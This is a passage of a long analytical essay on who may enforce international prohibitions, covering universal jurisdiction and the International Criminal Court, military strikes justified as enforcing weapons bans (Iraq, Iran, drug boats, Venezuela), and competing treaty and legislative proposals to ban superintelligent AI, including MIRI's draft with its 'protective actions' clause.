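African governments have made the same complaint about the International Criminal Court. Everyone it had tried by the end of 2017 came from Africa. In 2015, South Africa let Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, leave the country despite the court's warrant for him. It then announced that it would withdraw from the court, but later reversed that decision.

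The International Criminal Court can justify its focus on Africa better than the Belgian judges could. Uganda, Mali and several other African states themselves asked it to investigate. Many African states also joined the court, while many governments in Asia and the Middle East did not, so it had jurisdiction over more cases in Africa. But the Security Council can also refer cases from states that have not joined, and it has done so unevenly. It referred Sudan and Libya, but Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria in 2014. Russia, China and the United States, three of the five states with a veto, reject the court's authority and have not joined it, yet they can vote to subject other states to it.

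More recently, the International Criminal Court has issued arrest warrants for leaders with powerful allies, including Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in 2023 and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in 2024. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several judges. Belgium's parliament had quickly rewritten its law after American threats in 2003. No parliament can do the same to the court's law, but the court has no police and relies on states to make arrests.

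### The crimes against humanity convention

Governments are now negotiating how much universal jurisdiction to include in a treaty on crimes against humanity, which, unlike genocide and torture, have no convention of their own. A preparatory committee met at the United Nations in January 2026, and about 65 states had proposed amendments by the middle of the year. The talks are due to continue until at least 2029. Schuetze and Wetzel (2026), two Amnesty International staff members, describe the dispute over jurisdiction in a contribution to a *Symposium on Prosecuting Asia-Pacific Crimes*.

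The draft follows the prosecute-or-extradite pattern, but it also lets the state holding a suspect hand him to an international court. That state must tell the other states that could try him. It must give due consideration to a request from the state where the crimes took place, but that state has no priority over the others.

China wants to delete the clause on suspects found abroad, which would leave jurisdiction mainly to the state where the crime happened and the states of the offender and the victims. Singapore and Türkiye would apply the clause only to citizens of states that join the convention. Türkiye would also give priority to the state where the crime happened and the state of the accused. According to Schuetze and Wetzel, supporters of such limits include governments that dislike any criminal jurisdiction other than their own, and governments whose soldiers serve abroad and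 might face charges there.

Limiting the clause to citizens of member states would meet Lord Browne-Wilkinson's condition that the accused's own state must have agreed. It would also let a government protect its officials by not joining, and a government committing such crimes has the strongest reason to stay out.

The case for giving the home state priority is better, since its courts are closer to the witnesses and the evidence. Schuetze and Wetzel object that a state holding a suspect would in effect have to ask permission to try him, and that his government could then delay or sabotage the case. They add that a suspect's ability to travel suggests that his own country is not seriously investigating him. That inference is weak, because he may have fled to escape a serious investigation. The International Criminal Court's rule of complementarity offers a compromise, under which the home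 state would go first only if its prosecution was genuine. But under this convention, the state holding the suspect would probably be the one to judge that.

### Unequal justice and abuse

A government abuses universal jurisdiction when it uses it to harass its enemies or convict people without a fair trial. Kissinger and Browne-Wilkinson expected such abuse, but Langer looked for it and found little sign of it. Several NATO countries tried former Yugoslavs, but many of those cases began before NATO's war with Yugoslavia in 1999, and the accused were immigrants, not important leaders. Of the 32 defendants, courts acquitted five completely and ten on some charges, which would be unlikely in show trials.

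By that standard, the trials have been incomplete rather than abusive. A Chinese official's escape from trial does not make it unjust to convict a Rwandan who helped to massacre his neighbours, and the conviction leaves the survivors better off. But the gaps favour powerful states, whose officials can predict that nobody will try them, so the trials do little to deter the people who can do the most harm. It is also hard to ask weak states to accept a rule that stronger ones can have repealed.

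The good record also depends on which states have used the power. All thirteen states that held trials in Langer's first count were democracies with independent courts. He thinks authoritarian governments have little reason to copy them, because trying foreigners for atrocities would draw attention to their own crimes. That may deter a government that fears criticism or retaliation, but it would not restrain a powerful one that controlled its judges and wanted to try a weaker neighbour's officials. The rule that let Belgium try Rwandans would give that government the same jurisdiction.

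## When powerful states use force to uphold a ban

Some states have enforced bans by bombing or invading countries they accused of breaking them. The dispute is over whether a state that uses force in the name of a common prohibition can keep to that purpose. Britain's campaign against the slave trade gives reason to doubt it: the campaign began with searches at sea and led to attacks on Brazilian harbours and the overthrow of a king. The main cases since 1945 concern nuclear weapons and, since 2025, drugs.

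### The Charter's ban on force

The UN Charter of 1945 forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's territory or independence, with two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and Article 51 lets a state defend itself or help defend another state "if an armed attack occurs". A state that relies on Article 51 must report to the Council immediately, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) stresses that this state bears the burden of justifying the force. Neither exception covers enforcing a treaty. A government that secretly builds a weapon it promised not to build breaks the law, but that breach alone does not give any other state the right to bomb it.

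Lawyers disagree most about whether a state may use force before it is attacked. Some allow force only after an attack. Others also allow it when an attack is imminent, meaning that an enemy clearly intends to strike and little time remains to stop it. A few would let a state strike much earlier, to prevent a danger that may take years to develop. Middle East Eye quotes the legal scholar Marko Milanovic as saying that most international lawyers consider this last view untenable.

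The rule on imminent attacks goes back to 1837, when British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels. In the correspondence that followed, the two governments agreed that a state may use force in self-defence only when necessity leaves "no choice of means". Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) takes this to mean that a state must first exhaust diplomacy. The force must also be proportionate to the threat.

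After the Iraq war of 2003, the UN secretary-general asked a panel of senior figures whether these rules still worked. The panel's report, *A more secure world* (2004), accepted force against an imminent attack but opposed any rewriting of Article 51. RFE/RL reported that the panel wanted states to take urgent but not yet imminent threats to the Security Council. The panel also proposed five tests for the Council to apply, including whether the main purpose of an operation was to stop the threat, "whatever other purposes or motives may be involved". This standard is realistic because states seldom fight for a single reason, but it leaves a lot of room to argue about which purpose is the main one.

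States can also respond to a breach without force. A countermeasure is a normally illegal act, such as suspending a trade agreement, that an injured state takes to make the offender comply. *Police Your Own* (Strasberg and Gherezghiher, 2025) explains that countermeasures must be proportionate and reversible, and must stop once the offender complies. Governments disagree about whether a state that has suffered no injury may use them. In statements about cyberattacks, Estonia, Austria, Costa Rica, Ireland and Poland have accepted this in some form, while France and Canada have rejected it. If Estonia's view were widely accepted, any state could respond to a breach of a common ban with countermeasures, but not with force.

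The plea of necessity excuses a state for breaking an obligation when doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. It can apply even if the state harmed by the breach has done nothing wrong. In 1832, Portugal took property from British residents to supply troops who were putting down unrest. Britain's own lawyers advised that a treaty protecting the property did not stop Portugal from doing what its safety absolutely required. Schaller (2017), in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, warns that governments can easily abuse the plea. He argues that it cannot justify military action, because the ban on force is a peremptory norm, a rule that no state may set aside.

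### Iraq's reactor and the raid on Syria

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Israel had decided on its own that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, had found that Iraq was keeping to its inspection agreement.

The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a clear violation of the UN Charter, and even the United States voted in favour. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026) quotes the American reasoning that there was no evidence Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that a state's mere capacity to destroy another did not justify force against it.

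Israel kept to its stated purpose, since it bombed one site and left. But Iraq remained interested in nuclear weapons after the raid. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had spent the 1980s building a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some historians think the raid drove Iraq to start it, while defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later.

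In 2007, Israel bombed a building at Al Kibar in Syria. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Both governments kept quiet about the raid, few others objected, and as far as anyone knows Syria never rebuilt the site. This is the strongest example in favor of a limited strike. But Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law in Amsterdam, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that silence does not change the law. He finds no sign that states have accepted a right of "forcible counterproliferation", or attacking a country to stop it from acquiring nuclear weapons.

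### The invasion of Iraq

The 1991 Gulf War ceasefire terms required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously declared Iraq in breach and gave it a final chance to cooperate with inspectors. The United States and Britain then failed to win support for a resolution authorising an invasion, and invaded in March 2003 without one. According to Just Security, the American legal argument relied on Iraq's breach of the ceasefire resolution, which in the American view allowed the war to resume, and not on preventive self-defence.

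The Council had judged that Iraq was in breach, but the United States and its allies decided for themselves that the breach called for an invasion. Their evidence came from their own intelligence services, and the inspectors, who had been back in Iraq since November, did not confirm it. Two weeks before the invasion, the head of the IAEA told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said he needed some more months.

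Iraq had no such stockpiles. The American team that searched the country after the invasion reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its chemical weapons at about the same time. American and British inquiries also found in 2004 that their countries' intelligence services had relied on unreliable information (The New Arab, *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*, 2026).

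When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, there was almost no weapons programme left to stop. If disarmament had been the whole purpose, the inspectors could have finished their work with far less bloodshed and expense. But the United States had officially sought to remove Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, since 1998, and the ban on his weapons gave it a legal argument for doing so. American troops occupied the country and stayed until the end of 2011. More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the violence.

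### Iran

Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67% and let inspectors verify this. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later went far beyond the limit. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports that by June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb. Inspectors were still visiting Iranian sites almost every day.

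On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board voted that Iran was breaching its inspection agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, the day of the planned visit. In a letter quoted by Just Security, Israel told the Security Council that it faced an "existential and imminent threat". On 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i.* (2025) justified the strikes as the collective self-defence of Israel and described them as "directed solely against the Iranian nuclear programme".

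The board's vote established only that Iran had broken inspection rules, and the agency's head said he had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Most lawyers thought the attack was illegal, though the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* defends it as a response to an imminent attack. Gill replies that experts disagreed about how close Iran was to a weapon, that nothing showed Iran was preparing to use one, and that negotiations were still going on.

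The 2025 strikes lasted twelve days. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The nuclear programme was now one aim among several. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) lists protecting American forces, allies in the region and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. According to the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), the military objectives also included destroying Iran's missiles, missile factories and navy.

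In that statement, the State Department's legal adviser argued that the 2025 conflict with Iran had never ended, so the United States did not have to show again that force was necessary. He did not claim that an Iranian attack was imminent. Just Security answers that he confused two bodies of law. The rules that protect civilians and prisoners apply once an armed conflict exists, and the capture of one soldier may be enough to create one, but those rules do not settle whether anyone was entitled to start fighting. Russia was already fighting in Ukraine before its full invasion in 2022, but that did not make the invasion legal. President Trump had also announced an "Official END" to the 2025 war. If the adviser were right, a state that had once fought lawfully could attack again months later without new grounds.

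The adviser made a better argument in a footnote. He wrote that the last real chance to stop a nuclear attack may come before the enemy has a bomb, so a rule that makes the defender wait could make self-defence useless. This is a serious problem for the usual test of imminence. But the United States argued against Israel in 1981 that a dangerous capability is not enough to justify force, and a state that may strike before the capability exists needs very little evidence. The footnote's argument also did not fit the facts of February 2026 well. Shortly before the war, the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that Iran was "not enriching right now". Middle East Eye reported that Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said hours before the attack that Iran had agreed never to hold material for a bomb. More talks were due the next week.

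The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but they also ended most inspections. The Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report of 13 November 2026. Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in 2025. Seventeen months after Iran declared the Isfahan plant, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. The agency also could not account for the 440.9 kilograms, though it believed that much of Iran's most enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. Iran can probably enrich less uranium than before, but outsiders know much less about how it is using what it has.

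The war with Iran has killed at least 8,000 people, according to The New Arab. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Says New Israeli Strikes on Iran 'Would Certainly Make Sense'* reports that the United States blockaded Iranian ports in April and resumed the blockade in July after a ceasefire broke down. Iran was still keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed in early December. CBS News' *Live Updates* reports that Trump no longer thought he needed a deal with Iran to end the war, although a ban on Iranian weapons would be very hard to verify without one.

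### The Proliferation Security Initiative

The United States also leads the Proliferation Security Initiative, a programme against these weapons under which it claims no new right to use force. The initiative grew out of an incident in December 2002, when Spanish forces boarded the *So San*, a freighter from North Korea, and found Scud missiles hidden under sacks of cement. Yemen had bought them legally, so the United States had to let the ship go. President George W. Bush announced the initiative in May 2003.

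More than a hundred governments now support the Proliferation Security Initiative. They commit to stopping shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related materials in their own ports, waters and airspace, and to considering letting other states board their ships. Each government acts under its own national law. Boarding a ship on the high seas normally requires the consent of its flag state, which Liberia and Panama gave through their boarding agreements.

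Its supporters' favourite example is the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying parts for uranium centrifuges to Libya in October 2003. At the German government's request, the owner sent the ship to Italy, where officials removed the parts. That December Libya agreed to give up its nuclear programme. It had been negotiating with Britain and the United States since March, so the seizure was at most one reason for its decision. But nobody died, and Libya let inspectors watch the programme being taken apart.

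The initiative has kept to its purpose largely because every government involved can refuse to help. For the same reason, it can do little about a country that makes its weapons at home or ships them under the flag of a state that refuses boardings. North Korea, for example, tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

### The drug-boat strikes

For years the United States boarded suspected drug boats and prosecuted their crews. On 2 September 2025 it began destroying such boats from the air. By 1 December 2026 the strikes had killed at least 249 people and destroyed 81 vessels in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, according to a CNN count reported in Scripps News' *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*. CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea* reports at least 246 deaths. The higher total includes about 23 people who survived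 the first explosion but were never found.

The administration has told Congress that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that the people on the boats are "unlawful combatants". It says that a classified Justice Department opinion lets it kill them without going to court. It also says that the strikes are self-defence and reduce the drug supply and the number of fatal overdoses.

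Self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter requires an armed attack, and selling people drugs is a different kind of crime, even when the drugs kill them. If smuggling something deadly counted as an armed attack, Mexico could claim a right to bomb the Americans who smuggle guns to its gangs. Under the law of the sea, a navy may not even board a registered foreign vessel for carrying drugs unless the flag state agrees. According to Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026), UN special rapporteur Ben Saul said in September 2026 that the boat strikes were unlawful and might plausibly be crimes against humanity.

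Even if the United States were at war with the cartels, it could not lawfully kill shipwrecked people who had stopped fighting. In the first attack, the military struck again while two survivors were trying to climb back onto the boat. The Defense Department and several Republicans in Congress said the two might still have been taking part in the fight.

The American government has published no evidence that the boats it strikes carried drugs or had links to cartels, so nobody outside the government can check whether it is hitting the right ones. Ecuadorian fishermen who sued in November 2026 allege that two drones from an American ship struck their boat that March and severely burned two of the 17 crew. Ecuador's navy had searched the boat a few hours earlier and found nothing illegal. A mistaken air strike may leave no survivors to complain, whereas after a mistaken boarding the crew go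 home and the owner can claim compensation. American forces have also sent at least three captured survivors back to their own countries, which is hard to reconcile with attacking them as enemy fighters.

The strikes probably do little to prevent overdoses, because fentanyl, the drug behind many American overdose deaths, mostly comes overland from Mexico. In September 2026 Rubio said he would seek the approval of allies in the region because working with them was "the most effective way to do it", but said the United States would still blow up boats alone if it had to.

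### The raid on Caracas

On 3 January 2026, four months after the first boat strike, American forces bombed targets around Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela and flew him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. Venezuela's interior minister said about 100 people had died, and Cuba reported that 32 of them were Cubans.

The American ambassador told the Security Council that the raid was the arrest of an indicted fugitive, not a war. The United States had not recognised Maduro as president for years, so it denied that he had a head of state's immunity. Neither point answers the main objection, which is that an American court may have jurisdiction over a drug smuggler, but under the *Lotus* rule that gives American forces no right to seize him in Venezuela. Israel also had no right to seize Eichmann in Argentina, though its agents, unlike the American forces, did not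 bomb the country. The UN secretary-general called the raid a dangerous precedent.

Within hours, Trump expanded the aim beyond an arrest, announcing that the United States would run Venezuela until it could arrange a transition and that American oil companies would go in. According to Just Security, he then threatened Mexico, Colombia and Cuba with military action and revived his threat to annex Greenland. Just Security also argues, citing his own remarks, that the success in Caracas encouraged him to attack Iran.

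### Why the aims grow

Ambition explains some of this, but another reason is that force alone cannot verify that a weapons ban is being obeyed. Bombing can destroy a factory but cannot show that there are no others. The attacker needs inspectors for that, and a government under attack has little reason to let them in. The attacker can then keep bombing whatever looks suspicious or try to replace the government with one that will cooperate. Israel could stop after one raid in 1981 and in 2007 because each time it wanted to destroy a single building.

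States have to some degree tolerated certain uses of force that lacked a clear legal basis. Gill lists as possible examples the raid on Syria, NATO's bombing over Kosovo in 1999 and the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962. He thinks other states may excuse such acts only if no negotiated settlement was within reach and the force went no further than the emergency required. Cuba is the most useful of his examples because the United States chose to stop ships carrying weapons instead of bombing the missile sites. That gave the Soviet Union time to agree to withdraw the missiles, and the withdrawal could be observed from the air and at sea.

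Having the Security Council decide would stop a state from judging its own case, but the Council cannot easily control an operation once it has started. In 2011 it authorised force to protect civilians in Libya. NATO's air campaign went on until rebels had overthrown and killed the country's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. Russia and China, which had abstained instead of using their vetoes, complained that NATO had gone far beyond the resolution. They later cited Libya when they blocked Council action over Syria.

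## Who may enforce the proposed bans on superintelligent AI

As of December 2026 no treaty in force bans superintelligent AI, so no state has any special power to stop another from building it. Existing controls are national or voluntary. The European Union's AI Act binds companies that offer powerful models in Europe but does not prohibit superintelligence. In the United States, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 setting up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Congress has done little to restrain the industry. In Britain, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked in a House of Lords debate in January 2026 what plans the government had to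 propose an international moratorium (Hansard, 2026).

Researchers, campaigners and a few legislators have drafted bans on superintelligent AI. The drafts differ widely on who may act against a violator and who decides whether a violation has happened.

### Two drafts from one institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, is offered as an illustration and says its drafters are not well versed in international law. In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published another version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial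 Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which keeps the article on enforcement almost word for word but changes who oversees it.

Both drafts would bar members from using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Developers had passed the upper limit before either draft appeared. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Members would also have to use monitored facilities for any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would restrict research into better training methods too, because better methods let developers do more with fewer operations.

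### Who may take protective action

Article XII of the treaty draft lets members take "protective actions", including cyberattacks on AI projects, seizures of chips and military strikes on data centres. Any member may act if it has credible evidence that a state or private group is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to start. The member judges the evidence itself and does not need permission from the other members, the UN Security Council or the International Superintelligence Agency, the inspectorate that the treaty would create.

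Protective actions may target a state that never joined the treaty. A treaty normally imposes no duties on outsiders, but Article XII treats them as able to violate this one's limits. Under Article XV, a state that leaves must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains open to protective actions afterwards.

Under Article II of the draft, members assume that any AI development aims at superintelligence if it breaks the training limits without the agency's authorisation, so the acting state does not have to show what the builders intended. The assumption would apply to a government that used 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train a better translation model without authorisation, though an attack on it would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

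Under the draft, members should use protective actions only as a last resort, after measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The draft waives these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which it does not define. This exception could cover many cases, because ten thousand H100 chips running at half their rated speed would pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days, while sanctions usually take months to have any effect. Passing the limit is a long way from building superintelligence, so other states might well have time to wait, but the state that wants to strike decides whether there is enough time.

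Article XII justifies this enforcement as self-defence. It declares that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every member, and it cites Article 51 of the UN Charter. Vattel reasoned similarly about poisoners and arsonists. If every state is affected, limiting enforcement to affected states excludes none of them. The power would come from a treaty, but among the treaty's members it would work like universal enforcement.

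The reference to Article 51 does not settle whether the strikes would be legal, because most lawyers reject force against a danger that is still developing. The members could not widen the self-defence exception by treaty, since the Charter overrides conflicting treaties. They would at least have consented in advance to action against one another. For example, a member would arguably have accepted, when it signed, the seizure of any of its freighters carrying a large cluster of chips. A non-member would not have consented, and the Law of the Sea convention gives no navy the right to board its ships in search of chips.

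Similar agreements often leave the use of force unstated. Scher and colleagues explain in their notes that they wrote it into the text because they think a threat deters governments better when everyone knows about it, and because a written power can have written limits. As precedents they cite the Security Council's powers, the Stuxnet cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it defied weapons inspectors, and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. The Security Council's powers are a poor precedent for a power that each state uses on its own judgment. The other cases show that states take such actions, which is all Scher and colleagues claim for their precedents, but not that the law allowed them.

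### Limits on a protective action

The draft forbids members from using a protective action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a government, extracting resources or pursuing broader military objectives. This rule is meant to keep the aims of an action from expanding, as they have in other uses of force. The invasion of Iraq would have violated it. The draft also forbids permanent occupation, but it does not mention long temporary occupations like the one in Iraq.

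The rule on civilians is looser, requiring members to minimise harm to them "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The laws of war would still apply, and they are stricter. They forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive, whatever the mission requires.

The acting state must publish a statement at the start, or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the action's protective purpose, name the targeted activities and assets, and commit the state to stopping once specified conditions are met. The United States has offered less than this about the boats it destroys. But the state does not have to publish its evidence, so outsiders could check whether it had kept to its stated target but not whether that target was the right one.

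A protective action ends when the agency certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, when someone verifies that the target has surrendered or destroyed its chips, or when the acting state decides that the threat has passed. A member can start an attack on its own judgment, but in principle the agency can make it stop. In practice, the agency could certify very little without access to the site, and a country under attack may refuse to admit inspectors, as Iran has done.

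Other members promise not to treat a "measured" protective action as a provocation or retaliate against it. This promise also binds the member whose data centre was destroyed, though its government would probably argue that the strike was not measured.

### Who reviews the action

In the treaty draft, an executive council reviews each protective action after it has begun. The five permanent members of the Security Council have seats, and the members elect ten other states. The council decides by majority with no vetoes, so eight votes could condemn an American or a Chinese strike. The council could then call for sanctions, require the offending state to give up AI hardware, or recommend protective actions against that state.

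Scher and colleagues propose a different council, which would begin with only the United States and China and could add others later. They reason that no AI agreement can work without these two countries, and that a small council can adapt the agreement faster. Their council must reach consensus to approve an inspection or amend the agreement. If it also needs consensus to condemn a protective action, either country could block a finding against itself.

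The two countries would also know more than any other, because the agreement's technical body must give them everything it collects to support their own checks on compliance. Other members would depend more on their own intelligence services. The United States and Portugal would have the same right to strike under Article XII, like Russia and Geneva in Marshall's example, but few countries besides the largest powers could find a hidden data centre on another continent and destroy it.

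A member that suspects another can take the slower route of demanding an explanation, which is due within five days. It can also ask the council to order an inspection, for which the host country must open the site within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues hope these deadlines are short enough that governments will wait for a ruling before they attack. Article XII does not oblige them to wait, and Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement could stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

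### The British bill

Two bills from September 2026 take the opposite approach, in which each country polices itself. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with a parliamentary lawyer, and the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement. It is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

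ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by what a system could do to Britain. It covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The main offences in this draft are:

- developing such a system, or helping to develop one, either intentionally or with reckless disregard of the risk;
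- deploying or operating one;
- working intentionally on AI that carries out AI research with little human direction.

An individual could go to prison for life. A company could pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with further daily fines if it carried on. The court would also confiscate the model and normally order its destruction.

The draft applies only narrowly to work done abroad, because someone commits an offence only if a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom. A manager in California who directs a project in London could be guilty, and so could an engineer in London who does much of the work on a model being trained on computers in Iceland. A British citizen who builds superintelligence in Nevada would commit no offence under the draft, but would under a rule like the Chemical Weapons Convention's, which applies to nationals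 abroad.

The draft defines superintelligence as a threat to British security, so Britain could cite its own security as grounds for trying a foreign developer who later arrived in Britain. The draft rules out such a trial, perhaps because its supporters want other countries to copy the law rather than resent it.

The draft would require the home secretary to prepare plans within six months for dealing with a superintelligence project inside or outside the country, including how the armed forces and intelligence services would respond. It gives them no new powers overseas. The home secretary would also have to seek a worldwide ban with inspection, enforcement and measures to induce other states to join. The draft leaves open whether states that joined could act alone.

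### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar released the text of their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The bill would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

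Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Under that penalty, a company would be forced to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The summary defined superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks. By the time the bill was introduced, the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described AI that exceeds humans across most domains. Both versions also covered AI that could disempower humanity.

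Sanders and Casar list three approaches for the rest of the world: international agreements, coordination with allies, and policies such as export controls. Their summary does not mention trials for work done abroad, and American courts presume that a federal law applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. The rule on funding might still apply to an American who pays for a foreign laboratory, because the payment could take place in the United States.

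The bill is unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans control. In November Casar suggested a narrower ban on AI that designs and builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support that ban in the next Congress.

Neither bill covers a foreign company that builds superintelligence in its own country with that country's approval. Sobel recognises this problem and calls for an international solution in PoliticsHome, arguing that a superintelligent system would endanger the country that built it as much as the rest of the world. He uses this premise to argue for negotiating a treaty. MIRI's drafters share the premise, but also use it to argue for a right to strike.

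### Trials and trade barriers

MIRI's treaty draft gives its members more power over foreign computers than over the people who use them. It allows a member to bomb a data centre in another country, but does not require members to prosecute or extradite the engineers who worked there. Each state punishes its own researchers under its own laws. An engineer who survived the strike could go to a third country and would have committed no crime under its law, unless that law covered her work abroad.

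A footnote in both drafts suggests that members could remedy this by extending the definition of crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence at the expense of everyone else. If members of the International Criminal Court adopted that definition, its prosecutor could pursue a researcher whose own country would not genuinely do so. Judges would weigh the evidence before anyone was punished, which is a much stronger safeguard than a review after an air strike.

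The court's reach would be limited, however. The United States and China, the centres of frontier AI development, have not joined it. Under the court's statute, even a member could protect its laboratories by declining to accept the new crime, because the court would then have no jurisdiction over that crime when the member's nationals commit it or when it happens on the member's territory.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes enforcing AI standards through trade restrictions, without trials or force. States would set up an International AI Organization to certify countries, not companies. It would check whether each country's laws and regulators met agreed standards for overseeing AI. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose production relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries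 specialised chips. The scheme is partly modelled on the international bodies that assess countries' aviation safety and their controls on money laundering.

If a certified country let one of its companies train a forbidden model, it could lose its certificate, and its carmakers might then be unable to export cars designed with AI. Those carmakers would have a strong reason to press their government to act against the AI company, although they would suffer for something they had not done. No other state would need to enter the country or board its ships, because every state already controls what crosses its own borders. The excluded country could still complain under trade agreements. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to a military project.

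MIRI's treaty draft would also restrict trade. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to any non-member, even one that had never tried to build superintelligence. The draft would therefore penalize states for staying out of the treaty, whereas Trager and colleagues' scheme penalizes them for failing to regulate.

| Proposal | Who may act | Against whom | Who judges the violation |
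|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty draft | Any member | Any state or private group, including non-members | The acting member, with later review by a council of 15 |
| Scher and colleagues | Any member | The same | The acting member, with later review by a council that starts with the United States and China |
| ControlAI's bill | British authorities | People and companies that do a substantial part of the work in Britain | British ministers and courts |
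| Sanders and Casar's bill | American authorities | People and companies under American law | The new federal department and American courts |
| Wider crimes against humanity | The International Criminal Court's prosecutor | Mainly people linked to states that accept the new crime | The court's judges |
| Trager and colleagues | Certified countries, at their own borders | Uncertified countries | The certifying organisation |

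### The case against any ban

Opponents think banning advanced AI would be a mistake, whoever enforced the ban. On the day the Sanders and Casar bill was announced, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that the bill would give up tangible benefits and hand China a strategic advantage without eliminating the risks (ITIF 2026). Scher and colleagues at MIRI partly agree about China. They estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, which is why they want a ban that covers every country.

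They also accept that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and creating some openings for authoritarian governments. They consider this worthwhile because many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. Someone who thinks the danger is remote, or that developers can manage it as they go, has little reason to accept these drawbacks.

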